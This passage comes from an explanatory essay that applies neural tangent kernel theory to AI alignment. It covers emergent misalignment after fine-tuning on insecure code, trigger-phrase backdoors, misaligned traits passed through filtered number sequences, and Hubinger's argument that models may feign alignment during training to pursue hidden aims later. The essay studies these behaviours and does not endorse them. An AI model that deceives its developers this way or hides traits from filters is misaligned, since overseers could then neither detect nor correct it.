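Ren and Sutherland use the formula to suggest why fine-tuning can strengthen some hallucinations. Training a model on the answer to question B also makes phrases from that answer more likely after a similar question A, so the model may use a fact from B's answer when it answers A.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. If DPO continues for too long on a fixed set of answers, even the preferred answers can become less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect, which occurs when training lowers the probability of an answer that is already improbable.

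A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose that a model chooses between three one-token answers and that training lowers the logarithm of the rejected answer's probability. Let K be a multiple of the identity table, so that a push on one logit doesn't spread to the others through the network, and let the learning rate times that multiple be 2. Each logit then changes by twice its answer's probability, minus 2 for the rejected answer. The results depend on how likely the rejected answer was:

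| Answer | Rejected answer unlikely: before | After | Rejected answer likely: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Rejected | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Other | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

When the rejected answer is already unlikely, pushing it down frees little probability for the other answers but still raises their logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The model's most likely answer gains the most, and the preferred answer loses about half its probability.

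DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. If both pushes acted on this one list of probabilities with equal strength, the parts that cause squeezing would cancel. In longer answers, however, each push acts on its own list of probabilities after the first token where the two texts differ. From then on, it affects the other answer only through the kernel, so the cancellation can fail.

On this account, it helps to use rejected answers that the current model would give. On-policy DPO does this by drawing its training answers from that model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, also links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model has already learned to avoid but that still produce a large gradient.

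### Emergent misalignment

The most important test case for safety is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice.

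Betley and colleagues trained ten models on the undisclosed insecure code and six in each of three comparison groups. The first group trained on secure code, the second on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless reason, such as a security class, and the third was jailbroken, or trained to comply with harmful requests. Only the models trained on undisclosed insecure code became broadly misaligned. In a further experiment, models that learned to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase were misaligned only when the phrase was present.

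*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes later work that found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can change a weight matrix in only one direction, was enough to cause it. This suggests that the models already had a feature that affects many kinds of answers and that a rank-1 change could strengthen it. It doesn't show that the training was linear, since such a change can still be large.

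The influence formula offers a natural explanation for how training on insecure code can lead to hostile answers, though the two seem unrelated. If the same pretrained features affect both, their gradients have a large inner product, so training on one changes the other. A harmless reason in the prompt can prevent this spread by changing both the prediction gap and the gradients.

A fixed kernel can even produce the trigger effect. Suppose each training prompt with the trigger pushes towards bad behaviour by 1, and each one without it pushes away by 1. Let the kernel value for two prompts be 3 if both have the trigger or both lack it, and 2 otherwise. A new question with the trigger then gets a net push of 3 − 2 = 1 towards bad behaviour, and the same question without it gets 2 − 3 = −1.

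But it is easy to choose kernel values that fit a result after the fact. In a follow-up article in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the phenomenon as unexpected. To show that the kernel explains it, researchers would have to compute the kernel between the training examples and test questions before fine-tuning, predict which answers will change, and then train the model.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) seem to have published the closest test, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that models' activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations on training prompts and test questions in similar directions. Both findings fit the kernel explanation, because the inner product of hidden activations is one component of the NTK. But a predictor based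 on activations might identify questions that tend to draw bad answers after any harmful training, rather than measure their similarity to the training data.

The same study tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow task equally well without the broad misalignment, but found no strong example. This result would be expected with a constant kernel and squared loss, because every schedule that fits the data from the same start then gives the same function. But it is weak evidence for a constant kernel, because a network that learns new features could also reach similar solutions repeatedly.

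If the kernel explanation is right, people can't tell which data are similar just by reading them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment.

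The linear approximation suggests how this could happen. Suppose that a teacher and a student start from the same parameters and that fine-tuning then moves the teacher's parameters by δ. To first order, the teacher's output at a number sequence x now differs from the student's by g(x) · δ. One step of training on that output under half the squared error moves the student's parameters by η (g(x) · δ) g(x). The inner product of this movement with δ is

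η (g(x) · δ)²

which is never negative. Every number sequence therefore moves the student either in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, whatever the sequence is about. This doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will carry over, because the effect on another prompt still depends on the kernel. But it shows why removing suspicious numbers may not be enough.

### Whether reinforcement learning stays near-linear

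Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for the kernel view, because a model may train for a long time on answers it generates itself. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) applies the influence formula to reinforcement learning. Each sampled answer contributes a term like the one for fine-tuning, multiplied by the answer's reward, which includes a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour.

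Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts. One comes from training the output layer, W. It equals the inner product of the hidden vectors at the two prompts and acts on each token separately. The other part comes from training the layers below. Because it contains W, it can make the logits of different tokens move together. With random initial weights, this coupling disappears at infinite width, but pretraining can give related tokens related rows in W.

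In two language models with about three billion parameters each, the hidden vectors pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. Tomihari proves that if the inner products between hidden vectors are never negative, the first part of the kernel pushes up the sampled token most in every context. Rewarding an answer the model already tends to give therefore makes it more confident in general, which could explain why its answers become less varied.

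Tomihari drops the higher-order terms because the learning rate is small. This justifies the formula for each step but doesn't show that the kernel stays the same over thousands of steps. The paper's own method depends on the kernel changing. It trains the output layer first to make the second part of the kernel more informative before the rest of the network trains.

Other evidence shows that reinforcement learning builds mainly on what a model can already do. Tomihari cites work by Yue and colleagues, who found that rewards for correct answers mostly reweight solutions the model could already produce. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B that initially gave the target answer 42.8% probability could learn from the reward. Versions that gave it 0.0% never produced it during training and did not improve. This pattern fits the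 reweighting of existing features, but it would occur whether the kernel stayed fixed or changed, because a model can't receive a reward for an answer it never gives.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) offers more direct evidence against lazy training. It examines what happens to information that doesn't affect the reward when reinforcement learning includes a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. With a weak penalty, transformers kept much of this information, but the directions representing it rotated by 20 to 77 degrees. In a lazy network, the hidden representations would barely move. The rotated directions may account for only a small part of the hidden vectors, so the NTK as a whole could have changed less.

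The penalty that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use limits how far the parameters move from their starting values, which tends to preserve the linear approximation. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning instead limits changes in the output probabilities, which can stay similar while the representations behind them change. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the NTK throughout a long reinforcement learning run on a large language model, so it is unknown how long the near-linear description lasts.

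### What fine-tuning inherits

Where fine-tuning is close to linear, the new behaviour equals the pretrained behaviour plus a weighted combination of the pretrained gradients. These gradients act as features learned in pretraining, and the fine-tuning data determine their weights. The kernel view can explain why a few examples are enough to change behaviour on many prompts, and why corrections affect some prompts more than others.

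The kernel view can also describe how fine-tuning comes to favour one goal over another. Suppose that a pretrained model has features for what the user wants and for what a rater will approve of, and that the two agree in all the fine-tuning data. This is the same situation as with the coin and the end of the level. In the diagonal network, doubling the initial weights on the coin reversed which feature lazy training favoured. Similarly, if pretraining leaves one of the two features with larger weights, fine-tuning can favour it even though the fine-tuning data don't distinguish between them. If we know the pretrained features, the kernel view predicts which one fine-tuning will favour, but it doesn't explain why pretraining made that one stronger.

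The kernel may also change during fine-tuning instead of staying fixed at its pretrained value. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) distinguishes multiple regimes of feature reuse, and *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) studies transfer in a limit where features can change.

Even fully lazy fine-tuning could give a model a represented goal it didn't have before. A pretrained model may have a variable that stands for an outcome, such as the user being satisfied, because tracking that outcome helps it predict text. It may not yet use this variable to choose actions. Fine-tuning changes every layer slightly, and together these changes can make the model's actions depend on the variable. The model would then meet the definition of having a represented goal, even though fine-tuning formed no new feature.

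## What alignment arguments have drawn from the kernel picture

In 2021 and 2022, alignment researchers began using the kernel picture to argue about whether trained networks would deceive their developers. If training only selects among functions already available in the untrained network, a dangerous one might be there from the start. And if the outcome hardly depends on the path training takes, a theory of which functions networks tend to learn might be enough to predict the outcome.

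### Selecting a solution or building one

The debate grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin, who proposed it, found that large, randomly initialized networks contain small subnetworks that can be trained alone to about the same test accuracy as the full network in a similar number of steps. In a stronger version that became popular among alignment researchers, one subnetwork is already fairly good at the task before training, and training strengthens it and suppresses the rest.

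Wentworth argued in 2021 that the stronger version is implausible for anything complicated. A few random neurons might detect edges, but the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with their size that no real network would start with a neuron that responds to dogs. Commenters pointed to experiments in which researchers made useful classifiers by deleting connections from a random network without changing the remaining weights. One of these networks classified 65% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

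Wentworth replied that deleting connections changes what the remaining neurons compute, so deletion is a kind of training. He imagined a network with many connections between every pair of neurons, with strengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Deleting the right ones could turn it into any circuit of that size, but it would be odd to say that the original network contained anything useful. Another commenter cited a follow-up study of large image classifiers, in which the winning subnetworks appeared only after a short period of ordinary training.

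In place of subnetworks, Wentworth proposed that the lottery tickets are functions in the tangent space, the set of functions that the linearized network can express:

f₀(x) + g₀(x) · (θ − θ₀), for any choice of θ

The random initial parameters θ₀ determine this set, and training finds a member of it that fits the data. Under squared loss, this means solving a system of linear equations, which a single step of Newton's method could do in principle, although gradient descent takes many steps. Wentworth added that he was not confident enough to bet against someone who knew the subject well.

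On this view, training selects a function from the tangent space, not a circuit that already works. Such a function is a weighted sum of the network's gradients, and the untrained network need not contain any part that computes it.

A commenter suggested testing the idea by finding the best function in the tangent space directly and comparing it with an ordinarily trained network. The study that interstice described was essentially this test. It compared networks with their own initial kernels, and the kernels were clearly less accurate on the harder image datasets. Fort and colleagues found that linearizing after a few passes through the data worked much better. So training an image classifier of practical size does not simply find a function in the tangent space at its random starting point, though late in training it may come close to finding one in a later tangent space.

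### Whether an untrained network already contains deception

Abram Demski, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, argued that, on certain forms of the lottery ticket hypothesis, a network may contain deceptive agents before any training has taken place. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Call the ordinary training process T. Someone clever enough could design another process, T′, that gives the network the same behaviour on T's examples but harmful behaviour on certain other inputs. Attackers who plant backdoors in training data already do something similar.
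2. If training only selects from what the initial network contains, the harmful circuit that T′ selects was there before training.
3. This circuit performs as well on T's examples as a harmless one does.
4. Training on T therefore cannot rule it out and might select it.

Demski questioned safety arguments that resemble a proof by induction. They assume that an untrained network is not deceptive, then try to show that each training step keeps it that way. If the network contains a deceptive circuit from the start, the assumption is false and the induction fails. Demski originally devised the argument about deceptive circuits to discredit a strong form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that it was.

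One commenter suggested that harmless circuits might outnumber and outweigh the deceptive one. Demski accepted this as a possible answer, if someone could work out the mathematics. The same commenter asked whether T′ might create the deception instead of finding it. By analogy, brainwashing could make a person turn violent at a code word, but that would not show that the person had been violent all along. Demski agreed that this explanation would remove the worry, and thought it fitted the original lottery ticket hypothesis better than the tangent-space version.

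Another commenter doubted that a trace of deception would survive training. Lying helps only if it is done well, so gradient descent might remove a clumsy attempt before it became useful. Demski replied that this would vary between training methods. A further objection was that a rock also "contains" deceptive agents if one counts every computation that some interpretation could find in it.

Training a linearized network does not pick at random among the tickets that fit the data perfectly, as the two-layer ReLU kernel shows. The most pessimistic reading in these discussions was that training discards every other ticket and then does pick at random, so the result would probably be deceptive if deceptive tickets outnumbered honest ones.

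Suppose that T consists of a single input at 0° with the label 1. Let an input at 60° stand for a situation that arises only after training, in which an output of −1 would be harmful. T′ trains on both inputs, with the label −1 for the second. The tangent space contains both solutions, and both fit T perfectly. If the initial output is zero, the squared distance from the initial parameters to the nearest ones that fit labels Y is

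Y · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

This is 1 for T and 3.78 for T′. Gradient descent on T always ends at the nearest solution that fits T, and that solution's output at 60° is 0.47. The harmful function is in the tangent space, but training on T does not reach it.

When initial outputs are random, the trained network's output again depends partly on chance. In the NTK limit, the output at 60° after training on T has a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.57 across initializations. It is negative in about 20% of networks and below −1 in about 0.5%. These percentages depend on the architecture and on how similar the new situation is to the training data, not on how many harmful functions the tangent space contains.

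In the kernel limit, "deceptive" can likewise only mean a pattern of outputs that are correct in training and harmful elsewhere. The network does not form a representation of the training process or a plan to wait for training to end.

If training builds features, the second step of Demski's argument fails, and T′ shows only that the network could become deceptive, not that it already is. The starting assumption of the inductive safety arguments also becomes plausible, but the concepts that a deceptive plan needs, such as the difference between training and deployment, form later. A proof that every step preserves honesty would have to cover the steps that create those concepts.

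*Exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* takes a position between selection and construction, in which some random circuits are slightly useful from the start and training reinforces them. As one component of a circuit improves, the others become more useful, so the components' gradients grow together and the network can improve suddenly. The diagonal network behaves similarly when its initial weights are small.

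Demski's argument is stronger when training starts from a pretrained model, because pretraining on human text can teach a network about lying and how developers train models. T′ might then only have to strengthen an existing circuit, as fine-tuning seems to do in emergent misalignment. Anyone claiming that fine-tuning preserves honesty therefore needs to show first that the pretrained model is honest.

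### Two routes to deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model has an aim its developers didn't intend, and behaves well in training because it expects this to help it survive until it can pursue that aim. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. Such a model acts the same during training as one that shares its developers' aims, so which of the two training produces depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that decide between solutions that fit the data equally well.

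Hubinger considers whether training has high or low path dependence. If it is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each happens to learn first. If it is low, they all converge on essentially the same simple solution. His evidence for high path dependence includes copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after being fine-tuned on the same data, and reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail by chance. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, in which networks eventually settle on an exact algorithm whatever they did earlier. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but takes both possibilities seriously.

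In each case he assumes that training is demanding enough to force the model to understand the intended objective fully. For CoinRun, this would mean training with the coin in many places. He then compares three kinds of model:

- An internally aligned model has the intended objective built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims at whatever its developers want, and works out what that is.
- A deceptively aligned model has its own long-term aim and does what its developers want as a means to it.

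Under high path dependence, the model first learns rough proxies, such as moving right, while also learning about the world. At some point it has learned more about the intended objective than its proxies reflect, and gradient descent can improve its performance by making its actions depend on that knowledge. Hubinger thinks internal alignment is unlikely because it requires nearly perfect proxies before the model understands the training process, and each improvement to a proxy helps less than the last.

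Corrigible alignment avoids this problem but requires an accurate pointer to what the developers want. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, which fails if a human raised it. Refining the pointer takes many steps. The deceptive route takes fewer, because gradient descent only has to extend the existing proxies into the future. A model with the goal of collecting coins indefinitely, and with an accurate picture of how training works, will do whatever training rewards now so that it can collect coins later. Its performance no longer depends on which proxy it has, so gradient descent does little to correct the proxy.

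Under low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished algorithms on simplicity and speed. All three models need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how much information is needed to specify their objectives. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole intended objective, however complicated, while a deceptive one can have any simple long-term aim. There are also many more such aims than correct objectives. Speed counts against deception, because the deceptive model has to work out that cooperating serves its aim before it can act.

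### Where the kernel limit fits

The NTK limit belongs with low path dependence. A commenter on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* remarked that it "simplifies away any path dependence during training". This is nearly right, but chance can enter through the initialization as well as through the order of the data, and the two infinite-width limits differ in both respects:

| Limit | Does the random initialization affect the trained function? | Does the order of the data affect it? |
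|---|---|---|
| NTK limit | Yes, through the initial output | No, once the network fits all the data |
| Feature-learning limit | No | It can |

Agreement between runs with different random seeds is not evidence for the kernel picture. The small transformers that learn modular addition all reach the right answers, but the wave frequencies they use vary with the initialization, so the low path dependence of their outputs does not extend to their internals. Grokking, which Kumar and colleagues explain as a departure from lazy training, is not evidence for the kernel picture either.

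The evidence from BERT is also ambiguous, because fine-tuned copies could disagree without having learned different features. Standard fine-tuning adds a randomly initialized output layer, and a lazy network's initial output affects its predictions on unfamiliar inputs even after it fits the training data. Fort and colleagues' image classifiers are clearer evidence of path dependence, because copies that split at the start of training and differed only in the order of their data ended in different regions of low loss.

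Neither of Hubinger's arguments works in the NTK limit, however. The argument from high path dependence requires gradient descent to connect the model's knowledge of its training to its choice of actions, and the limit excludes that kind of internal change. The argument from simplicity depends on a prior that favours objectives with short descriptions. The kernel measures simplicity by Y · Θ⁻¹ Y, which depends only on outputs, so models with different secret aims but identical outputs count as one function.

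That function's probability reflects how many random parameter settings produce it. But the number of aims someone can list is a poor guide to that count, and the two could differ enormously. The kernel limit has low path dependence, yet the conclusion about deception does not follow there. Hubinger later acknowledged in an online exchange that applying theories of inductive bias to real systems is risky, but he thought dropping the mathematics would be riskier still. He turned to experiments.

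### Gradient descent as sampling from a prior

Hubinger's other evidence for low path dependence comes from Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with redrawing all of a network's weights at random until the network fits the training data. They estimated how likely each method was to produce a given function and found the probabilities similar, though not identical.

If training by gradient descent were equivalent to randomly sampling networks that fit the data, the chance that it produces a deceptive model would equal the share of deceptive models among those networks. Developers could change this share by changing the data or the architecture, but not by changing the route that gradient descent takes.

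For an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, both methods have exact answers. With one training input at 0° and the label 1, they give these outputs at 60°:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Share of networks with a negative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep random networks that fit | 0.61 | 0.56 | 14% |
| Gradient descent on both layers, NTK scaling | 0.47 | 0.57 | 20% |

The two distributions overlap heavily, so they would look similar in a broad comparison. But gradient descent produces negative outputs nearly 50% more often, which matters if those are the harmful ones. Even when the overall correlation is strong, the estimated probability of a rare and dangerous outcome can be substantially wrong.

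Interstice's more basic objection was that randomly sampled networks do not learn features at infinite width, whereas gradient descent can if the output has the right scaling. The two methods must therefore work differently, and they probably generalize differently.

A defender of the sampling view replied that features matter for compression but do not improve generalization. A very narrow network cannot express a complicated function unless its early layers have suitable weights, so it has to learn features. A very wide one has enough random features that it does not need to learn any. Interstice asked why three ways of fitting the same function should generalize alike: widening the network until training only the last layer is enough, redrawing all the weights of a narrow network until they fit, and training the narrow network by gradient descent. The defender agreed that the three would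 not generalize exactly alike. He also said his view would remain a conjecture until someone could rigorously compare sampled and trained networks of finite width.

They also disagreed about what happens inside a sampled network. The defender thought conditioning on the training data might change the hidden layers even where it did not affect the outputs. Interstice later found a paper showing that, at infinite width, the weights in every layer but the last keep their original distribution.

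A third participant said that no evidence showed trained networks consistently beating matched Gaussian processes by a wide margin, but added that the tests had used small tasks. For some targets, theory now supports interstice's position. Ghorbani and colleagues' lower bound also covers the kernel that describes sampled, infinitely wide, fully connected networks. On the cubic target, this kernel needs far more examples than a network that finds the relevant direction, so learning features improves generalization as well as saving neurons. The question remains open for narrow networks, because drawing random weights until one fits a realistic dataset would take far too long.

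### Whether a prior over functions is enough

Some commenters on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* accepted that the NTK is the wrong prior but questioned whether the right theory must involve features. Bayesian learning multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the data. Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian learning that considers every computable hypothesis, has no hidden layers or features. On this view, real networks might generalize better than their kernels because they have a slightly better implicit prior, which the NTK only approximates.

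Interstice answered that any prior accurate enough to predict networks would probably have to explain feature learning, at least implicitly. Researchers have found intermediate neurons that have identifiable functions, such as detecting curves, and that must have changed substantially during training. Pretraining on a related task is also useful because of features. Interstice argued that it would be a strange coincidence if features contributed nothing when a network trains on one task.

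The two-cue example gives some support to the case for a prior. With very small initial weights, the diagonal network finds the minimum-L1 solution, which is also the most probable solution under a prior proportional to e^(−|w₁| − |w₂|). This prior predicts which cue the trained network follows without describing how any weight grows. The NTK mispredicts this network because the NTK's prior is Gaussian, and another prior over functions avoids this problem.

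Path dependence is harder to accommodate. Bayesian updating multiplies probabilities, which can be done in any order, so a Bayesian learner with a fixed prior ends with the same beliefs whichever example comes first, while a feature-learning network may not. Yang and Hu's example of a network with permanently inactive neurons also shows that two networks can compute the same function but respond differently to further training. A prior over functions cannot distinguish them. If path dependence is high, an accurate theory therefore needs to describe something about the network's internal state, though not necessarily anything a person would recognize as a concept.

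How much this matters for alignment depends on the task. A developer choosing between two training sets might only need to know which behavioural goal each would produce, and an accurate prior could be enough for that. It would not be enough to check one finished model for a hidden aim, because a prior gives the odds across many possible networks and cannot show which kind a particular run has produced. Hubinger calls transparency, the ability to see what happens inside a model, the most important thing for alignment to solve, because deceptive and honest models behave identically in training.

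### The kernel as a baseline

A more modest proposal is to use the NTK as a baseline without feature learning. In another online discussion, a commenter suggested listing the phenomena that the NTK cannot explain and asking which theory predicts them best. Someone asked whether the NTK had ever explained why language models can do one real-world task and not another. The commenter knew of no such explanation but saw a clear way to look for one, by working out which functions transformer kernels learn easily. Another idea was to study the individual examples that a network classifies correctly and its kernel does not, since these might require several learned circuits to interact.

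Researchers have since done parts of this. Boix-Adserà and colleagues worked out when a transformer's kernel generalizes to new symbols, and Göring and colleagues used the kernel to measure the benefit of feature learning. The baseline can also be informative when it agrees with the network. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's hardest context task, the kernels predicted the mistakes that feature-learning networks made, so the data and architecture were enough to explain them.

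The same comparison could help researchers study goal misgeneralization. If a lazy CoinRun agent learned to play well but still ran past the coin, that would show that an agent can behave as if it has the wrong goal without representing that goal internally. But lazy networks can be very slow to fit their data, as Chizat and colleagues' image classifier was, so the lazy agent might fail because it had not learned to play.

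### The value of learning theory for safety

Simon and colleagues argue more broadly for a theory of deep learning, an emerging science they call "learning mechanics." Safety is one of their three reasons for pursuing it, along with scientific understanding and practical engineering. They argue that a technology is difficult to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter. They also expect that if AI systems take over much of the research, people will need their own understanding of deep learning unless they are willing to let those systems police themselves.

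Much of Simon and colleagues' case concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by identifying their internal features and circuits. Researchers in that field often assume that features correspond to directions in a hidden layer, that each occupies only part of the network, that few are active at once, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. Simon and colleagues want learning theory to establish when these assumptions hold and to explain how circuits form, much as evolution explains why organisms have the parts they do.

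They compare learning theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. This places goals furthest from the theory, with interpretability in between. They also think the NTK limit is probably the wrong infinite-width limit to study, because its hidden representations do not change. Their argument that theory is valuable for safety therefore rests mostly on work beyond the NTK.

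*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response posted in April 2026 by the LessWrong writer LawrenceC, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained things researchers had already observed. The main exception is µP, which lets developers tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one, but the review says even this could have come from experiments or simple toy models. Its most important objection for safety is that the programme has no hope of explaining the algorithm a particular network has learned, and so could not serve as a rigorous auditing tool.

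A few days later, LawrenceC partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The post credits mean-field theory and Tensor Programs with cumulative progress and experimentally confirmed predictions. Mean-field theory includes the infinite-width limit with the factor 1/n, and Tensor Programs is the series of papers in which Greg Yang and colleagues developed µP. LawrenceC had remembered µP as one brilliant researcher's invention but now traced much of it to earlier studies of how signals pass through random networks.

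The retraction does not cover the NTK, which the post calls beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn". The post also repeats the common but mistaken claim that only the last layer's training matters in the limit.

LawrenceC used µP as an example to show that theory can produce something useful at all. When a commenter said that µP seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, LawrenceC agreed that it has no such relevance by itself, except that it might discourage people from using NTKs as their simplified model of a network.

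Correcting the NTK for finite width may not make it a good model. A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an earlier post in the same debate, argued that the NTK with higher-order corrections keeps most of its poor generalization because the expansion still starts from a trivial theory. Mean-field theory instead starts from one in which features already change. This is a reason to doubt that Roberts and Yaida's first correction could describe networks whose features change a great deal, though the commenter gave no measurements.

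People also disagree about where to look for a better theory. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that sophisticated theory's failure to explain language models is evidence that the missing complexity lies in the data. LawrenceC replied that data alone cannot explain generalization, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. The two-cue example supports LawrenceC's point, because networks trained on the same data made different choices depending on their initial weights. Simon and colleagues likewise want both a theory of data and a theory of learning.

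In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025) argues for a different theory, which relates the data to the structures that form inside a model. Hoogland compares the present to the age of steam, when engineers needed a science of engines to prevent disasters. The theory would help researchers interpret trained models and choose training data that lead to the behaviour they want. But singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, and commenters on LawrenceC's second post disputed how much it explains about gradient descent. One expected the gap between the two to prove smaller than it looks. The size of that gap is also the unresolved question in the dispute over Mingard and colleagues' results.

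The kernel picture has one practical use that bears on safety, data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it most. Simon and colleagues list data attribution based on the NTK among the theoretical tools that already work on small parts of deep learning. A developer who found a harmful answer could use it to look for the examples responsible, including ones that seem unrelated to the answer. It works best with gradients from a trained network, which reflect the features the network has learned. It can identify the data behind a behaviour without showing whether the model represents a goal.
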